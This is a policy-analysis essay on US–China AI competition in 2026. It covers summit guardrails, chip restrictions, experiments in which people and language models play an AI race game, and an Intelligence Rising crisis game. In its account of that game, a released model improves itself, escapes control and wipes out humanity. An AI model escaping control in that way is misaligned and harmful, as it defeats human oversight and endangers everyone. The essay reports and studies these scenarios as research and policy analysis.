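Trump's public position in September fits a race for a prize. He said the United States would not be putting on "brakes", and The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He did not mention any effect the resulting danger might have on China. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

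At the same time, both governments took small steps together to reduce the danger. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met at the White House, the administration announced a dialogue on AI. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two leaders also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the countries would keep competing.

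Like other kinds of openness, a channel for reporting incidents could help rivals stop together or help one pressure the other. How governments use the channel will reveal more than its existence does. A report that came with an offer to stop similar work if the other side did too would suggest coordination, while one that came with a demand would suggest bargaining through risk.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November. By the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump, who had been reluctant in September, announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" and remarked that super intelligence might be "too super". An NPR report carried by KJZZ gives no details of the guardrails and notes that Trump was under pressure from growing technology outages at home.

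If the guardrails bind both countries equally, they will fit the view that rivals want to stop together. Under the bargaining view, the more frightened side should make the larger concession. Neither government appears to have given up much so far, so the announcement does not favor either view. Domestic trouble may also explain Trump's change of position better than anything China did.

Bessent revealed on 20 November that part of the agreement was to always involve people in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. The promise limits the use of AI in war, not its development, so even a perfect version would leave the risk from training more capable systems unchanged.

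When CNBC asked how the United States could cooperate on military AI and still win the race, Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. A government that used the race as leverage would link cooperation to competition, by offering to slow down in return for something or threatening to speed up if it did not get it. Officials might hide such a link from the public, but they would still have to make it clear to Beijing.

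The chip restrictions of 16 November look more like coercion, because they came just before a summit and hurt the other side. But the pressure came from withholding technology, not from raising the chance of a shared disaster. If the restrictions slowed Chinese development without speeding up American work, they might even have reduced that chance. The timing alone cannot show whether they were meant to coerce China or only to preserve the American lead, and there is no sign in the Chinese account that Washington offered to lift them in exchange for a concession on AI.

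### People and language models in a repeated race

Experimenters can vary the danger in ways that history does not. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired about 340 people in a simple race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's current choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

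The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Winners then faced a risk of losing everything they had earned. This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers always kept their points from the rounds.

The table gives a player's expected points in a race of average length if each player makes the same choice throughout.

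| This player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, each player does best by matching the other, as in the earlier coordination games. But the players could change their choice every round, which makes restraint fragile. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe choice against a player who always chooses Safe creates only a 10% risk of losing everything. Otherwise it wins the whole prize, which raises the expected payoff from 59 points to 99. Safe play can last only if each player expects the other to respond to an Unsafe choice.

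In a planned comparison of the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe. People's general attitudes to risk, measured with a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The rival's last move did predict them, and in one of the fuller statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe.

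Falling behind also seemed to encourage Unsafe play, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first move. The researchers ran these unplanned analyses after their original predictions failed, so another experiment should test the results before anyone relies on them.

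*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team that included both earlier researchers, put seven language models in the same race. It compared 60 records of play for each model with the play of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

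Players with similar averages behaved differently. Human players spread across all eleven patterns of play the researchers identified, while each model usually kept to a few. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players, and for two Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and gave the right expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When they gave a model the arithmetic for the current round, its rate of Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. They describe their results as exploratory and limited to the models and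 prompts they tested. Qwen was not among the seven models compared with people, so those models may not make the same errors.

This race has limited bearing on the dispute over brinkmanship, mainly because a winner's setback does not hurt the loser. A player therefore cannot frighten its rival by taking more risk. Players also cannot offer terms or give way in return for something. The human results support the idea that people respond in kind to a rival's restraint or recklessness, but they can't show whether people would concede to escape a shared danger.

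### A crisis game in Paris

Policy games include a shared disaster but lack the controls of an experiment. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams represent governments and companies developing AI. In August 2025, TIME published *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, by a reporter who watched twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers play the game in Paris.

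Early in the session, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to hold back its AI development. The moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Research breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team put anything into safety in the turn the reporter describes. Eventually one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped control and wiped out humanity.

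The players behaved much as the race view predicts. They distrusted each other, put their resources into capabilities and accepted a shared danger to be first. The chip ban also raised the risk of war, but the American team apparently imposed it to slow China down, not to obtain a concession. In the reporter's account, nobody told a rival that the danger would continue until the rival accepted certain terms.

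One session is very little evidence, and the game's designers built some of the outcome into it by assuming that powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is likely to be dangerous. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong, which makes the game a poor test of whether governments would find another way out.

Officials have played similar games with better information. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process in 2022 in which officials from several departments played out American and Chinese actions against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended. Records of the exercises might show whether American officials ever considered using the shared danger to pressure China or thought only about winning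 and avoiding accidents.

### Evidence of real brinkmanship

A government that paid or ordered a laboratory to take a step the laboratory considered too dangerous would provide much better evidence of a threat than anything in 2026. A step with a private gain of 0.19 and a 5% chance of disaster is worth about −0.27 to a laboratory that counts disaster as a loss of 9 and expects no concession from a rival, so the laboratory would refuse unless someone made up the difference. The government might still just want to win sooner, so investigators would also need to find a demand that it had sent to the rival and a promise to stop once the rival complied.

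The government's behavior after a concession would be just as important. If it stopped the dangerous work even though the work was still profitable and the rival was still behind, the episode would be hard to explain as a race. If the work continued, either the threat had never been conditional or the government could not control its laboratories.

The rival's reasons for giving way also matter. A government might give way because it feared losing the race, wanted chips, or feared that someone would lose control of AI. Only the last reason fits brinkmanship over AI progress. Internal records like those historians have used to study the Cuban missile crisis could show which reason a government acted on.

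Researchers could adapt the race experiment without waiting for a crisis. They could make a setback wipe out both players' earnings and let either player end the race by accepting a smaller share of the prize. They could also remove Unsafe's extra speed and the 1.4 points it earns each round, leaving players no reason to choose it except to frighten their rivals. If people still chose Unsafe, and their rivals gave way more often as the shared risk rose, brinkmanship would work at least in the laboratory. Restoring the 1.4 points for some pairs would show whether a threat is less effective when the dangerous choice is also profitable.
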